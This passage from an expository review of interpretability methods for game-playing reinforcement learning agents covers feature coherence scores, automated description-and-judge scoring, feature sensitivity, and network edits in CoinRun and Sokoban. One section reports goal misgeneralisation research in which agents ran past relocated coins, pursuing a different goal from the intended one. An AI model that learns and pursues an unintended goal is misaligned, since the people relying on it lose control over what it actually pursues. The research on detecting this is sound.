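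All these scores depend on a list of concepts that someone wrote in advance. A feature that responds perfectly to an unlisted concept gets no credit. If speed isn't on the list, for example, the CoinRun feature's responses to the velocity square count only as false positives for "coin". Norton estimates that a Space Invaders policy needs more than 40 quantities, including the grid of aliens, their bullets and the shields, but Anand and colleagues' labels cover only seven variables.

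The list can also include concepts that the agent doesn't represent. Low coverage then reflects the list or the agent more than the autoencoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends first checking whether the model represents a concept, which researchers can do with a probe on the whole layer. They can then calculate coverage from only the concepts that pass.

A probe's errors can point to missing concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish normally searches through such exchanges before it evaluates the position, so its evaluation doesn't have to account for the capture, whereas AlphaZero's network has to look ahead itself. The errors therefore reflected a meaningful disagreement,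 although a low score alone would have suggested a poor representation. This was the first concept and layer the researchers tried, so they are less likely to have picked a lucky example.

Researchers can also start from the features and then look for their meanings, as in the study with the chess grandmasters. The study's first version, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for a single concept behind each plan, so it could miss plans that combine several ideas.

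Unless designers build an agent around named concepts, some of its features will probably match nothing on the list of concepts. A researcher can report how many active features are unmatched and show human judges a random sample of them. If the judges recognise a new concept, the researcher can write a rule that labels it automatically and test the feature on new games. The test needs new games because, with thousands of features and a growing list, some pairs will match by chance.

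## Automated scores that need no labels

If a feature matches nothing on a researcher's list of concepts, a program can estimate how coherent the feature is by measuring how similar the situations that activate it are. The program can compare the agent's own activations, compare images using another network, or have a language model describe the feature and then test the description. These methods can cover thousands of features with little effort. But they don't check their results against the true state of the game, so they can be wrong when their measure of similarity differs from a person's.

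Some scores for "monosemantic" features, meaning features with a single meaning, still need labels. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measure how differently a language model's neuron activates for each of several labelled concepts, so their score has the same limits as any other that depends on a list of concepts. A neuron also gets the maximum score if it is active for only one of the concepts, which could happen by chance if the neuron is rarely active.

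### Sparsity and compact clusters

Sparsity is the easiest property to compute, since it only requires counting how often a feature is active. But a feature active on 1% of frames could respond to coins, to one memorised level or to three unrelated things. In image models, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit is active and how well people understand it.

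Cluster measures look at the whole representation. A program treats the activations for each frame as a point, groups nearby points, and measures how tight and well separated the groups are. One common measure is the silhouette score. For frame $i$, let $a_i$ be the average distance to the other frames in its cluster and $b_i$ the average distance to the frames in the nearest other cluster. Then

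$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}.$$

With $a_i = 2$ and $b_i = 5$, the score is 0.6. A score near 1 means the frame fits its cluster well, and a negative score means the frame is closer to another cluster. The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of each cluster with its distance from the neighbour it overlaps most, so lower values are better.

Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, built clustering into the agent itself. They used four games from Procgen, a collection with procedurally generated levels that includes a version of CoinRun. A small extra network turns the agent's activations $h_i$ for each frame into a point on a flat map. To keep similar frames close together, it compares every pair of frames by

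$$p_{ij} = \frac{d_{ij}}{\sum_{k \ne l} d_{kl}}, \qquad d_{ij} = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{20}\right)^{-21/2}.$$

The same formula applied to the points on the map gives $q_{ij}$, and training minimises $-\sum_{i,j} p_{ij} \log q_{ij}$. A second objective moves eight cluster centres towards the points nearest to them. The agent's policy then receives the current cluster's index as an extra input.

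Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents naturally group frames by meaning, but their design makes this hard to establish. They explain that the two objectives together pull the frames of a cluster closer to each other, even in the agent's own activations. They plotted activations with t-SNE, a standard method for drawing such maps, and found no clear clusters in an ordinary CoinRun agent but many small ones in an agent trained with the module. The module therefore at least partly creates the clusters. It had little effect on how well the agents played, so it may be a good way to build a more interpretable agent, but the results are weaker evidence about agents trained without it.

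The researchers also compared trained and untrained networks on 50,000 frames per game. They measured how far the frames in a cluster were from the cluster's average image, pixel by pixel, and how often the agent switched clusters from one step to the next. In FruitBot, a game about steering through gaps in walls, training raised the pixel distance from 77 to 100 and cut the switching rate from 28% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues take the greater distance as a sign that the clusters group frames by meaning instead of appearance. Random clusters would also contain very different frames, but the agent would switch between eight equally large random clusters on about 88% of steps, so these clusters are clearly not random. A low switching rate isn't strong evidence of meaning either, because consecutive frames look alike and would tend to share a cluster even if the clusters were based on appearance.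 In the platform game Ninja, training left the switching rate unchanged at 27%.

Fifteen people also watched clips grouped by cluster, ten for each of three games, and answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 4.10 to 4.30 that a cluster's clips consistently showed the same skill, 4.16 to 4.36 that the clips matched the researchers' description, and 4.10 to 4.50 that the skills helped in understanding the game and the agent's decisions. The evaluators evidently found the clusters coherent, but they saw no clips from random clusters or from an untrained network, so it isn't clear how much lower those would have scored. In a game with few possible actions, even arbitrary groups of clips might seem to show the same skill.

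A good rating also didn't guarantee that the description named what the cluster depended on. In Jumper, the agent looks for a carrot using a radar in the corner of the screen, and the researchers described one cluster as "touching the carrot below". When they erased the carrot from one of the cluster's frames, the frame stayed in the cluster, so the cluster seems to depend on the radar. Yet Jumper had the highest average rating for how well clips matched their descriptions. In normal play the radar matches the carrot's position, so evaluators couldn't tell which of the two the cluster depended on.

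*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandey, 2025) compares five CoinRun agents using measures of geometry and attention, without human ratings. Two of the agents, a deep Q-network (DQN) and PPO, a widely used method that improves the policy directly, learned without curiosity rewards. The other three also got rewards for curiosity. One used ICM, which rewards an agent for reaching situations it failed to predict, and another used RND, which rewards an agent for reaching situations unlike those it has already seen. The fifth agent combined RND with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Pandey reports the following scores.

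| Agent | Silhouette | Davies–Bouldin | Entropy | Attention coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICM | 0.46 | 0.83 | 4.91 | 37.6 |
| Transformer with RND | 0.42 | 0.91 | 4.67 | 35.2 |
| RND | 0.39 | 1.02 | 4.38 | 33.0 |
| PPO | 0.34 | 1.18 | 4.01 | 31.5 |
| DQN | 0.28 | 1.46 | 3.73 | 28.1 |

Attention coverage comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a heat map of the parts of an image that influence the output. Entropy measures how varied the agent's trajectories are. All four columns rank the agents in the same order, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be. Pandey computed the first three from a separate network rather than the agents' own layers. He trained that network to compress and rebuild the frames each agent had seen, then measured the entropy and the clusters in its 32-number codes. These three scores therefore reflect which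 frames an agent visited. An agent that explores more of a level sees more kinds of scene, and these may form more distinct groups whether or not its own features are interpretable.

Attention coverage doesn't measure coherence either. A heat map that covers only the coin and the next obstacle would be easier to understand than one that covers a third of the screen, but it would score lower. Pandey warns against relying on clustering measures alone. The DQN agent did well on another of them, the Calinski–Harabasz score, but he suspects that its representation was compact because it was narrow and overfitted.

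His suspicion points to a general problem with compactness as a measure of interpretability. Suppose an agent has memorised its 100 training levels. Its activations might form 100 tight clusters, one per level, and get an excellent silhouette score. A person could work out what each cluster stands for but would learn almost nothing about how the agent plays. A feature that tracks the distance to the next buzzsaw is easy to understand but forms no clusters, because distance varies smoothly. Compact clusters are neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and in a test of the diversity hypothesis, a compactness score could even favour the agents that had memorised the most.

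### Similarity in another model's embedding

A second approach takes the images that activate a feature and asks another network how similar they are. The other network, called an encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that images with similar content usually get similar embeddings. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this to define a monosemanticity score. For a large set of images, let $\tilde a_n$ be the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$. The score is the average similarity of all pairs, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

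$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would give rarely active features scores near zero, which doesn't fit the reported scores of 0.9 and above.)

Suppose two pictures of coins activate the CoinRun feature at 1 and 0.8, and a picture of the character running at full speed activates it at 0.2. If the coin pictures have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and of 0.3 and 0.4 to the third, then

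$$\text{MS} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.16 \times 0.4}{0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16} \approx 0.73.$$

The unweighted average would be 0.53. With weighting, nobody has to choose how many top examples to use, but the feature's weaker second meaning has little effect on the score.

The scores depend heavily on the encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity between the embeddings of photographs in a varied collection was 0.52 for CLIP but only 0.07 for DINOv3, an encoder trained on images alone. A feature that responds equally to everything would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP. This probably explains why, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the original neurons at several layers of a CLIP model all scored between 0.47 and 0.50 with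 a CLIP encoder. Random photographs would get about the same scores, so these are not evidence of moderate coherence.

Zimmermann and colleagues automated a task that researchers had already used with people. A person sees images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then has to say which of two new images activates it more. In Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a program does the task with DreamSim, an image-similarity measure fine-tuned to match human judgements. Let $s(q, E)$ be the average similarity of a new image $q$ to a set of examples $E$. With $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the strong and weak examples, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the two new images, the program computes

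$$D = \big[s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-)\big] - \big[s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-)\big], \qquad p = \sigma(D / 0.16),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in a linear probe. The machine interpretability score is the average of $p$ over 20 such tasks, and 0.5 means guessing. If the strong image has similarities of 0.60 and 0.40 to the two sets, and the weak one 0.35 and 0.45, then $D = 0.3$ and $p$ is about 0.87. (The paper writes the constant 0.16 as a multiplier, but then no score could exceed 0.66, and many are close to 1.)

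An earlier study with human participants cost at least $12,000 and covered 767 units in nine models. Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to measure over 70 million units in 835 models. Models that were better at classifying images tended to have less interpretable units. In CoinRun, agents that generalised better had clearer features. These results don't contradict each other, because the CoinRun agents differed only in the number of training levels and the random seed, whereas the image models differed in architecture and training data.

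The examples and the test images both come from the extremes of a unit's activity, so the score, like a judge who sees only top examples, can miss a second meaning.

Researchers developed and tested both scores on image models using photographs. Sprites could mislead an encoder trained mainly on photographs. It may give all CoinRun images similar embeddings because their shared cartoon style outweighs their differences. It may also fail to distinguish a coin from a buzzsaw, since both are small and round. The velocity square is so small that a change in its shade hardly affects the embedding of the whole frame. Cropping the image around the active region helps with small objects, but enlarging a tiny patch to the size of a photograph makes it blurry and unlike the encoder's training data.

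A researcher could partly correct for this by measuring the average similarity $m$ between random frames from the same game and reporting $(\text{MS} - m)/(1 - m)$. If random CoinRun frames had an average similarity of 0.85, a score of 0.90 would fall to 0.33. With CLIP's average of 0.52 for photographs, the same score would fall only to 0.79. However, the correction doesn't help the encoder distinguish a coin from a buzzsaw.

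Filus and Pokuciński avoid the encoder altogether. They describe each image by the set of autoencoder units that are active on it, then take pairs of images that activate the unit being scored and compute the overlap of their sets:

$$J(B_n, B_m) = \frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}.$$

Suppose one frame activates units for a coin, a wall and a jump, and another activates units for a coin, a wall and a fall. The frames share two of the four units, so their overlap is 0.5. The unit's score is the average overlap across many pairs of frames. On image models, these scores mostly agreed well with embedding scores from DINOv3, and less consistently with those from CLIP.

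This method would need no knowledge of what sprites look like, but it measures whether the situations that activate a unit share a context, which isn't the same as sharing a meaning. A unit for coins would score well in CoinRun because the end of every level looks much the same. A unit for enemies could be just as coherent and score lower because enemies appear in more varied surroundings. A unit that responds to one memorised level might score highest, since frames from the same level activate many of the same units. Embedding scores have the same weakness, which matters most when comparing agents trained on different numbers of levels. Taking at most one frame from each level would reduce this problem, and a unit active in only one level would then get no score instead of a misleadingly good one.

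### Describing a feature and predicting its activity

Automated interpretation produces a description as well as a score. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, trace the standard procedure to a 2023 study of neurons in language models. A program collects examples that activate a feature, and a language model writes a description of what they share. A second model, the judge, receives the description with new examples and predicts which of them activate the feature. The score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

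The judge can answer in several ways. In simulation, it predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a version in which the judge rates every word from 0 ("nothing to do with the description") to 9 (the strongest possible instance). In detection, the judge only says whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the passage are highlighted, and the judge says whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In a game, the equivalent of highlighting words would be outlining part of a frame.

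In an invented example, a model has seen the coin feature's strongest examples and described the feature as "a coin is on the screen". The judge rates how well each of ten new CoinRun clips fits that description.

| Clip | What it shows | Real activation | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coin in full view | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Coin in full view | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Coin beside a wall | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | Running right at full speed, no coin | 5 | 2 |
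| 5 | Running right at full speed, no coin | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | Coin just entering the screen | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | Enemy partly off the screen | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | Empty platform | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Buzzsaw | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | Wall | 0 | 0 |

For detection, count a rating of 5 or more as a yes. The judge is right about clips 1 to 3 and 7 to 10 but misses clips 4 and 5 and wrongly accepts clip 6, so its accuracy is 70%. This depends on the cut-off. The usual way to avoid choosing one is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random active clip gets a higher rating than a random inactive one, with ties counting half:

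$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|I|} \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in I} \Big( \mathbf{1}[r_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = r_j] \Big).$$

Here $A$ and $I$ are the active and inactive clips and $r$ is the rating. Clips 1, 2 and 3 are each rated higher than all five inactive clips, and clips 4 and 5 are each rated higher than three, which gives $21/25 = 0.84$. Simulation scoring would use the correlation between the last two columns, which is 0.73. The same ten answers therefore give 70%, 0.84 or 0.73 depending on the scoring rule, so comparing scores from different studies requires checking which rule each study used.

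The choice of clips matters even more. If the researcher had taken all five active clips from the feature's strongest activations, they would probably all have shown coins, and the judge would have been right nine times out of ten with the same incomplete description. Taking clips from the whole range of activations reveals the second meaning. The description "a coin, or running right at full speed" would also reach 90% on the original clips, but the feature would still have two meanings, so a high score shows only that a feature is easy to describe. The choice of inactive clips matters too, because empty platforms are easy to reject, while the curved yellow-brown background shape that the real network mistook for a coin would be a much harder test. Ten clips are also too few to say much about one feature, since an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

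A score may be low because the feature is incoherent, because the first model described a coherent feature badly, or because the judge failed to recognise a buzzsaw in a 64 by 64 pixel image. A researcher can partly separate these causes by having a person describe a sample of the low-scoring features, and by testing the judge on clips whose contents can be read from the game's program.

Some studies leave out the prediction step. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a paper on language models, GPT-4o received a feature's strongest contexts, described the feature and graded it against a rubric. This takes less computation, but the description is never tested on new examples, so a plausible description of the top few contexts can earn a good grade. The score was an average over 100 features drawn at random from those that passed filters on activation strength and number of contexts, so it doesn't cover the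 features that failed them.

### Vision-language models and agents

Nearly all of this work concerns language models, whose features a text model can describe from passages of text. Among reinforcement learning agents, the language-model agents that play Diplomacy suit this method because their observations and moves are already text. For an agent that sees pixels, a vision-language model has to replace the text model, and few researchers have tried this.

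The robot study by Rogers and colleagues comes closest to the full procedure because it tested each description on new clips. Jin and colleagues also used a vision-language model, but used it to annotate events in their robot recordings. Matching features to those events tests whether a feature tracks a describable event without using the model to explain the feature.

Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, used vision-language models to extract human-defined rewards from gameplay recordings, then trained an agent on the result. They didn't examine the agent's features. A model that can label rewards in game footage might also be able to act as a judge, though they report difficulties and limitations even with extracting rewards. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025)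 is another sign of interest in the approach. Nobody appears to have published a describe-and-predict test of the internal features of an agent that learned a video game from reward. CoinRun would be a good place to start, because the game's program could check every answer the judge gives about what is on the screen.

### Feature sensitivity

A feature can have a clear description and still fail to activate in many of the situations that fit it. Clip 6 shows this on a small scale, since a coin is coming into view and the feature is inactive. Tian and colleagues call the property sensitivity and measured it in language models. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts that activate it and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature:

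$$\text{sensitivity}_j = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}\big[z_j(x_i) > 0\big].$$

They deliberately gave the writing model only examples, without a description of the feature. When they added automated descriptions in early tests, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. For example, if a feature responds to watermelons but is described as "fruit", a text about apples would fail to activate it because the description was too broad.

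In an autoencoder with about a million units, 1,347 of the features that Tian and colleagues tested had an automated interpretation score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but 82 is about 6% of the interpretable features they tested. This figure also leaves out most features, because only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed their filters. To pass, a feature had to activate on at least 15 texts in two million tokens (words or parts of words), and still activate when the text was cut short. Rare features and those that need a long context are therefore missing, and their sensitivity could be better or worse.

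The low scores don't seem to come from badly written texts. Annotators compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing each text's source. They rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Sensitivity also correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretation score, so it adds information to that score.

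Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 units to 0.85–0.87 in those with about a million, possibly because larger autoencoders have more specialised units, which can activate in place of a general unit on some inputs. For example, a unit for mathematics may stay inactive on algebra because another unit activates instead. The Sokoban autoencoder unit that was very precise about moves to the left but missed over a third of them may be a similar case. A researcher who chose the size of an agent's autoencoder only by how clear its top examples look could end up with features that look clear but each cover a small part of a concept.

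Tian and colleagues tested the method only on language models. In a game, the researcher could save states in which the coin feature is active and have the game redraw them with different backgrounds, wall shapes or obstacles. Using a model to draw the new frames is unnecessary and would risk the same strange responses as the synthesised images in CoinRun. If the feature stays active in six of ten new frames that still show a coin, its sensitivity is 0.6. The researcher still has to decide which changes should make no difference. For a recurrent agent, the researcher would also have to make the changes throughout the history that led to the frame, because changing only the last image would leave the agent's memory of the old scene in place.

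## Intervention tests of whether a feature does what its name says

A feature can be coherent and match its concept almost perfectly, yet play no part in the agent's decisions. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs, and later layers can ignore much of what earlier layers compute. Suppose the score that a CoinRun agent gives to jumping is

$$\text{jump score} = 3 \cdot \text{buzzsaw} + 2 \cdot \text{wall} + 0 \cdot \text{coin}.$$

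A person could easily name all three features, but changing the coin feature would never affect the agent's jumps. Watching the agent play wouldn't reveal this, because coins appear near long walls. The agent would therefore jump more often when the coin feature is active, even though only the wall feature affects the jump.

To find out, a researcher changes the feature, leaves the rest of the network alone and measures what happens. If $Y$ is an outcome, such as whether the agent dies, the average causal effect is

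$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a')] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a)],$$

where $a$ stands for the activations the network computed and $a'$ for the edited ones. An effect shows that the feature matters, but not that its name is right. Deleting a feature named "buzzsaw" should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its handling of enemies as it was. If the agent simply plays worse at everything, the effect is large but the name is still in doubt.

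### Changing the game

An early test of this kind changed the game rather than the network. Researchers had often explained the behaviour of Atari agents with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed these explanations and found that many were subjective and impossible to refute. They then turned some of them into testable predictions. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, saliency maps seemed to show agents attending to a tunnel through the bricks. If so, the highlighting should move with the tunnel. When the researchers rearranged the bricks to move the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably follow. They concluded that saliency maps are better for finding hypotheses than for explaining behaviour.

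The CoinRun researchers used attribution in roughly this way in the same year, then tested two of the features it suggested by editing the network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) left attribution methods out of their study of a Sokoban agent, citing the problem of subjective interpretation.

If an agent reacts when a researcher moves a tunnel in the game, the researcher learns that the agent uses the tunnel but not which feature carries the information. Testing a particular feature requires changing the network rather than the game.

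### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

The CoinRun researchers tried to make their trained agent blind to buzzsaws, and separately to enemies moving left. Each of these objects had its own direction $v$ in the third convolutional layer. To delete a direction, they used the projection

$$P = I - \frac{v v^\top}{\lVert v \rVert^2},$$

which removes from any activation vector the part that lies along $v$. They multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by $P$, so that this layer behaved as if it had received $Pa$ instead of $a$.

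In the invented matrix factorisation example, the coin direction was $(2,1,0)$ and the buzzsaw direction was $(0,1,3)$. Deleting the buzzsaw direction turns a pure buzzsaw response, $(0,1,3)$, into zeros, but it also changes a strong coin response from $(4,2,0)$ to $(4,\,1.8,\,-0.6)$, because both directions use the second channel. Deleting one feature can therefore slightly disturb others. In the real network, the directions were close to single channels, so deleting one was nearly the same as switching off a channel.

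The researchers ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had hit when it failed. The table gives failures as a percentage of levels.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction deleted | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction deleted | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
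| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Deleting the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, while the other three figures changed by no more than four levels in 10,000, so the name "buzzsaw" describes the direction's causal role well. The second edit is also a control for the first, since it shows that deleting a direction from this layer doesn't in itself make the agent hit buzzsaws.

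The second edit was less specific. The number of levels the agent failed because of enemies moving right rose from 12 to 97, far too large an increase to be chance. The researchers point out that enemies can turn around, so the agent may have overlooked an enemy moving left that was moving right by the time they collided. But the direction may also respond weakly to enemies moving right, and the counts can't distinguish these explanations.

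The last row shows how much of the agent's ability to avoid buzzsaws the edit removed. With invisible buzzsaws, the agent has nothing to detect, and it failed on 32.20% of levels. The edit therefore produced

$$\frac{12.76 - 0.37}{32.20 - 0.37} \approx 39\%$$

of the extra failures that complete blindness would cause. The researchers briefly tried repeating the procedure, but they couldn't get past about 50% without harming the agent's other abilities.

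So the agent has other ways to detect buzzsaws. This network has no connections that skip layers, so the information it still uses to detect them must also pass through the third layer, in directions that the researchers left in place. One candidate is the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The rest could be scattered across features in which a judge saw no clear meaning. A feature list can thus be right about what each named feature does and still omit much of what the agent relies on. This matters to an auditor who wants to know whether switching off a feature will switch off a behaviour.

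### Recognising coins and seeking them

None of the published edits changed the coin direction, and the result of deleting it would have been hard to interpret. Since the coin is always at the far right, an agent that runs right and survives will collect it whether or not it recognises coins.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the end of the level, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents often ran past the coin to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently as before. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When a small share of the training levels had coins in other places, the agents ignored the coin much less often.

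These were not the agents whose features the 2020 researchers rated, but the result shows that a clear coin feature can be poor evidence of what an agent has learned to pursue. A network could have a feature that responds to every coin and to nothing else. Activating it could raise the value function's output, since a visible coin means that the end of the level is near. The policy could still have learned to go right. In that case, the feature would affect the network's prediction of reward but not where the agent goes, and a researcher who measured only its effect on the value function would wrongly conclude that the agent had learned to pursue coins.

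A better test would combine both kinds of intervention. The researcher could put a coin on a side platform, check whether the agent turns towards it, then delete the coin feature and check whether the agent still does. If the agent ignores the coin even with the feature intact, no score for that feature can show that the agent's goal is coins. Taufeeque and colleagues give goal misgeneralisation as a reason to find out how networks represent their objectives, but their Sokoban experiments were about plans.

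### Good predictors with little influence

In Sokoban, the agent's next moves are themselves the concepts, so a researcher can check directly whether the agent obeys an edit. Taufeeque and colleagues used the weights of their linear probes to change parts of the agent's plan. For a probe with weight vector $p$, they looked for the smallest change to the activations $h$ that raises the probe's output to a chosen strength $\alpha$:

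$$h' = \arg\min_{h'} \lVert h' - h \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h' \cdot p \ge \alpha.$$

The solution moves $h$ along $p$ just far enough:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\, \max(0,\; \alpha - h \cdot p).$$

For example, let $p = (3,4)$, $h = (1,0)$ and $\alpha = 8$. The probe's output starts at 3 and has to rise by 5. Since $\lVert p \rVert^2 = 25$, the edit adds $0.2\,p$ to $h$, giving $h' = (1.6,\, 0.8)$ and an output of 8. If the output had already been 8 or more, the edit would have left $h$ unchanged. To make the agent push a box up, the researchers raised the output for "up" in this way and set the outputs for the other directions and for "no move" to zero.

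The average causal effect in the table is the percentage of edits after which the agent acted as intended, measured over 24,000 attempts on difficult standard levels. The researchers searched for the best edit strength for each probe separately.

| Probe | F1 (%) | Strength $\alpha$ | Average causal effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 30 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
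| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 10 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 40 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 30 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

F1 and causal effect are on different scales, so the gap between 86.4 and 49.3 means little by itself. Comparing rows is more informative. The probe for the next box predicted the future slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction, and both were reasonably good, but editing either concept hardly ever changed what the agent did. Box directions scored only 12 to 14 points higher in F1 but had at least seven times as much influence on the agent's behavior. Ranking these concepts by F1 would put the right one first but badly overestimate the influence of the next two.

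One explanation is that the agent plans the routes of the boxes and works out its own steps from them. A probe could then predict those steps without reading anything the network uses to choose them. Taufeeque and colleagues found some support for this in simple levels they designed. The agent-direction probe could keep the agent on one of two equally good paths around a single box, but when many paths were open, the box-direction probe guided the agent better.

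Even the box-direction edits failed half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent seemed to resist pushes that would obviously make the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when it would later have to come away from the wall. The agent may have processed the edited plan and rejected it, so these failures don't show that it ignores the plan. They therefore added a best-case measure, trying all three alternative directions in each situation and counting a success if the agent followed at least one without creating such a deadlock.

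The best-case figures count a success in any of three attempts, which would raise any success rate. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.493, at least one of three would succeed with probability $1 - 0.507^3$, or about 87%, slightly more than the 82.5% that Taufeeque and colleagues observed. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other probes, almost exactly the figures in the table. The increase is therefore no evidence that deadlocks caused the failures. Reporting how often the agent follows edits that don't lead to a deadlock would test this more directly.

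The researchers also tested whether features like these are enough to play the game. They removed the network's last layers, which normally choose the action, and combined the outputs of next-action probes across the game board. The modified network chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time in medium-difficulty levels, and it solved 102 of 687 levels too large for the original to process. The probed features must therefore contain much of what is needed to choose an action, although the original network may combine them differently.

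### Redirecting a whole route

Bush and colleagues studied a Sokoban agent of the same design and got much stronger effects from similar probes. Their probes read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each concept also had a class called "never". To edit a square, they simply added the probe's weight vector for the desired class to the activations there:

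$$g' = g + w_k.$$

In the example with $p = (3,4)$ and $h = (1,0)$, this would give $(4,4)$ and raise the probe's output from 3 to 28, far past the target of 8.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They marked every square of the short route as "never" at each step, and marked the start of the long route with the direction they wanted until the agent or the box had set off. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. This criterion is demanding because an agent merely confused by the edit would probably fail to solve the level. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with vectors of similar size from untrained, random probes.

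| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe (%) | Agent's route, random probe (%) | Box's route, trained probe (%) | Box's route, random probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random probes did surprisingly well, except on the box's route in layer 3. Their results also varied widely, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five probes for the agent's route, so some random vectors must have worked most of the time and others hardly ever. Disturbing every square of the short route may sometimes be enough to drive the agent off it, whatever the disturbance means. The meaning of the concept accounts for the difference between the columns, which is large for the agent's route but only 25 points for the box's route in layer 1. The researchers made the 200 levels of each type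 by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so the evidence is less broad than 200 separate designs would provide.

Bush and colleagues' results for the agent's movements seem to contradict the 7.1% that Taufeeque and colleagues found. The difference probably comes from how much of the plan each team edited. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the square where the agent or box currently was, and they suspect that contradictory information on other squares disrupted the network. Bush and colleagues also blocked the alternative route with "never" marks. When they left these out and only pointed the agent towards the long route, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The agent's own direction therefore seems to have limited influence unless the edit also rules out the alternatives. The levels also differed, since choosing between two prepared routes is much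 simpler than changing course in the middle of a hard puzzle. Taufeeque and colleagues say they needed their more precise edit to see any causal effects on hard levels.

Bush and colleagues also tried to make the agent play better, which an edit is less likely to do by accident. They built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs later. The agent solved none of them unless it got extra time steps to compute before moving. Adding the vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the box out of the way, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Results depended on the layer. In layer 2, editing the representation of the agent's path was very successful, but editing that of the box's path did no better than adding a random vector. A researcher who had tested box directions on these levels only in layer 2 might have concluded that they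 have no causal role.

### Agents with a layer of named concepts

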